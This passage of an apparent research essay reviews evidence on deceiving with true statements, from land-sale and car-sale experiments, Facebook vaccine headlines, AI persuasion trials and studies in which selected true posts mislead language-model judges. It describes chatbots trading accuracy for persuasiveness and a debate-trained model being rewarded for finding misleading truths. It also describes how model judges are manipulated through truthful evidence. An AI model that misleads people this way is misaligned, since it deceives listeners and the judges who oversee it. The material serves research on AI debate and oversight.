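The true but misleading answer lowered the sellers' price by about $7 million, nearly as much as the lie did. The experiment had only about 27 sellers for each answer, too few to show that the two work equally well. The results are compatible with the lie saving the buyer up to $3.7 million more.

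The sellers had asked a direct yes-or-no question and got an answer to a different one. Webber's advice to ask directly for missing information works only if the listener notices an evasive reply, and these sellers mostly didn't. Before they learned the truth, they trusted the paltering buyers about as much as the truthful ones. An opponent in a debate could have pointed out that the buyer had not answered the question.

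Asking directly still helps. Rogers and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never mentioned the fault to buyers who didn't ask about it directly. When asked, they were far more likely to reveal it, though some lied.

A second land experiment paired ordinary participants in an online chat and told the buyers either to palter or to answer accurately. Among the 98 pairs, 83% of sellers wrongly expected the land to be used for housing when the buyer had been told to palter, compared with 38% when the buyer had been told to answer accurately. The difference would probably have been larger if all the buyers had followed instructions. Only half of those told to be accurate gave a straight answer, and a fifth paltered.

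When the pairs reached a deal, paltering buyers made $1.6 million (16%) more than the other buyers. But 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% for the other buyers. When the failed negotiations are included, the two groups made almost the same average profit.

After the researchers revealed the deception, the sellers gave the buyers who had misled them with true statements 2.8 out of 7 for honesty, while those buyers gave themselves 5.0. The sellers cared about what they had been led to believe, even though the buyers could point out that their statements were true. In another experiment, people judged a misleading statement more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it.

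A rule against lying may therefore encourage paltering. In a used-car experiment, 550 people were asked by a buyer whether the car they were selling had ever had problems. It had twice failed to start. Everyone could admit this and have a 30% chance of making the sale and earning a bonus. Half of them could instead say that the car had never had problems, which raised the chance to 80%. The other half could instead say, truthfully, that it had started without trouble in very cold weather the week before, which raised the chance to 60%. More people chose the misleading truth (71%) than the lie (55%), even though it was less likely to earn them the bonus, and they rated it as more ethical.

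People seem to mislead with true statements partly to protect their opinion of themselves. A model trained to win debates may have no such motive, but a rule that punishes only false statements would give it an incentive to look for misleading true ones.

### Accurate stories and vaccination

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, used experiments with 18,725 people to estimate how much links shared on Facebook reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, the researchers showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. They combined the results with other people's ratings of the headlines and a language-processing model to predict the effect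 of 13,206 links that appeared on Facebook during the first three months of the vaccine rollout.

Links that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, according to a news report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. Unflagged links that raised doubts about vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

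Nearly all of the difference came from how many people saw the links. Flagged links received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, about eight million. A single Chicago Tribune story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, received more than six times as many. Flagged stories were more persuasive per view.

The comparison per view is more relevant to debate, where a judge reads both sides whatever their reach. It suggests that forbidding false statements takes away an advocate's most persuasive material, at least for headlines. The land experiment found no clear advantage for lying, but it was much smaller and concerned a question that the misleading answer seemed to settle.

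The Tribune headline shows why checking statements one at a time misses this kind of material. It reported that the doctor was healthy, that he died two weeks after the injection and that the authorities were investigating why. A fact-checker could confirm each of these statements. The headline left out how many people die in any two weeks without a vaccine being involved. If ten million people receive an injection and one in 1,000 would die in an ordinary year, about 385 will die within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. Readers who don't think of this may make the faulty inference, though it appears nowhere in the story.

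David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Walsh that headline writers should ask whether a headline is likely to create inaccurate perceptions, not just whether it is false. This standard is close to whole-argument honesty. A rival could answer the headline with one sentence on how many deaths to expect.

The 46-fold figure does not measure how many people the stories deceived. Unflagged stories counted as vaccine-sceptical if they suggested that vaccines could harm health, and a reader might reasonably hesitate after learning of a real risk. The experiments also measured intentions, not vaccinations, so Jennifer Allen's estimate that about three million more people could have been vaccinated without these stories depends on how closely people's behaviour followed their intentions.

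### Many claims in one conversation

A chatbot can make dozens of claims in a few minutes, far more than the one or two in a headline. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that conversations about politics changed people's minds more when the AI packed them more densely with information. Conversations were most information-dense when the model was told to use a lot of information.

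Across the trials, 81% of the AI's claims were rated accurate, with a mean accuracy score of 77 out of 100. The settings that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4.5 was told to use a lot of information, only 56% of its claims were accurate. The trials therefore don't isolate the effect of selectively presenting true statements, because about a fifth of the claims were inaccurate and the listeners couldn't tell which.

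*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with skilled human persuaders and concludes that the number of checkable claims could account for much of the AI's advantage. Human persuaders who made more claims also tended to do better. When the researchers constrained the AI, people rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less, but their ratings of qualities such as empathy were largely unchanged. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, and conversations with many claims may also differ in other ways.

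These results matter for debate because answering a claim takes longer than making one. Suppose an advocate makes 25 claims, of which 81% are accurate. An opponent with time to check three at random would most likely find one or none of the roughly five inaccurate claims. If every claim were true but chosen to favour one side, the opponent would find no errors and would have to show what the advocate left out while the judge was weighing 25 accurate points.

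The rival in Kenton and colleagues' experiment also won by writing more, until it had a word limit. Limiting the number of claims, as the physics trials did, removes this advantage but also restricts an honest advocate who needs many claims to make a sound case.

In the persuasion trials, nobody prepared a case against the AI. The listener could reply, and the human experts spoke separately with other listeners. The results show how a stream of claims affects people who are hearing one side.

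### Language models as the listeners

The judge in a debate may be a language model, and models can be deceived in the same way. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a selection of true public posts can lead models to believe something the posts do not establish. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 14 models and 1,090 rumours about six news events. Twelve models accepted more than 65% of the rumours.

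In one example, posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim and reported 92% confidence in its reading of the posts, although none of them gave the order of the deaths. In another, a model read a count of 13 people in a besieged Sydney café as a count of 13 hostages. The models filled gaps between true statements with guesses, then treated those guesses as established.

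In these tests, acceptance means that a model judged a claim to be supported when the posts did not support it. The claim could still be true, as some rumours are. But a judge must avoid accepting unsupported claims, because some of them will be false.

Further review helped little. When five copies of a model voted, the majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate model that saw the same posts and all five written analyses still accepted 58% to 70%. Five judges who make the same inference from the same posts provide little more evidence than one, though their agreement can look like independent confirmation.

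Hu and colleagues also tested whether a single post was responsible for misleading a model. They used six open models and 223 collections of posts, selected because they had already misled a model. Removing the most influential post changed a model's verdict from true to false in 15.5% of the collections, compared with 4.8% for removing another post at random. In most cases, removing even the most influential true post didn't change the verdict. A rival that follows one branch of an argument at a time could easily have the same difficulty.

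The models also reacted similarly to misleading and sound collections of posts. Hu and colleagues built artificial cases in which the posts did establish the conclusion. Three models accepted these conclusions at least 96% of the time, and individual posts influenced their beliefs in much the same way as in the misleading cases. How much a statement changes a judge's belief is therefore a poor guide to whether the change is justified.

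In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in question answering. Models often incorporated factually correct but misleading hints into their final answers, and often misjudged the same hints when shown them alone.

### Whether a reply undoes the effect

None of these studies tested a truthful but selective advocate against an informed rival in an argument long enough to hide the misleading part. Two earlier debate experiments did include a rival, and the table compares them with the studies above.

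| Study | Did a rival answer? | Could the rival answer well? | Was the argument long enough to matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and colleagues, land sales | No, though the seller could ask questions | No rival | No, the buyer's answer was very short |
| Allen and colleagues, Facebook links | No, fact-checkers only flagged falsehoods | No rival | No, participants read headlines |
| Persuasion trials | No, though the listener could reply | No rival | Partly, with many claims that could each be checked alone |
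| Hu and colleagues, true posts | No, the reviewers saw only the same posts | No rival | No, the published examples have three to eight posts |
| Irving and colleagues, handwritten digits | Yes | Yes, it saw the whole digit | No, the players revealed six pixels |
| Barnes and Christiano, physics puzzles | Yes | Mostly, though time was short | Yes, but debaters could also lie |

The physics trials come closest to an experiment on misleading people with true statements, but Barnes and Christiano did not publish counts of how often misleading implications fooled a judge or how often their meta-question corrected the problem.

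In the digit experiment, the honest player usually won, which suggests that a knowledgeable rival can undo much of the harm when there is little material to choose from. The experiment did not test whether this holds for a long review slanted by many small decisions.

Evidence on adding context is mixed. In the land experiment, sellers learned the truth only after naming their price, so the experiment can't show whether a correction would have changed the price. Their trust in the paltering buyers fell by almost two points on a seven-point scale, so a correction can at least reduce trust in the speaker. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that the Facebook researchers suggested tools like Community Notes, which lets users attach context to other people's posts, but did not test any.

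Hu and colleagues came closer to a test when they mixed the most influential posts into ordinary coverage of the same events. In that setting, the posts had no consistent effect on the models' beliefs. Ordinary coverage apparently weakens the effect of a suggestive detail, but a judge who depends on the advocate for information won't see that coverage unless the opposing advocate supplies it.

They also tried a check that adds no new facts. One model reads each post and decides whether the post, if accurate, would establish the claim by itself or only make it more plausible. The check flags a set of posts if they strongly promote a claim but none establishes it. It flagged 91% of the misleading collections and 4% of ordinary feeds about the same events. Telling four models the result of the check raised the share of claims they judged correctly by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

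The check resembles the meta-question, and it is encouraging that pointing out a missing link helped even though the judge saw no new evidence. But the check considers each post separately, so it can't recognise a conclusion that follows only from several posts together. Hu and colleagues also arranged posts in the same way around 80 claims that were not rumours, and in 61% of those collections no single post established the claim. A judge who relied on this check would reject many sound arguments, especially long ones whose support is spread over many steps.
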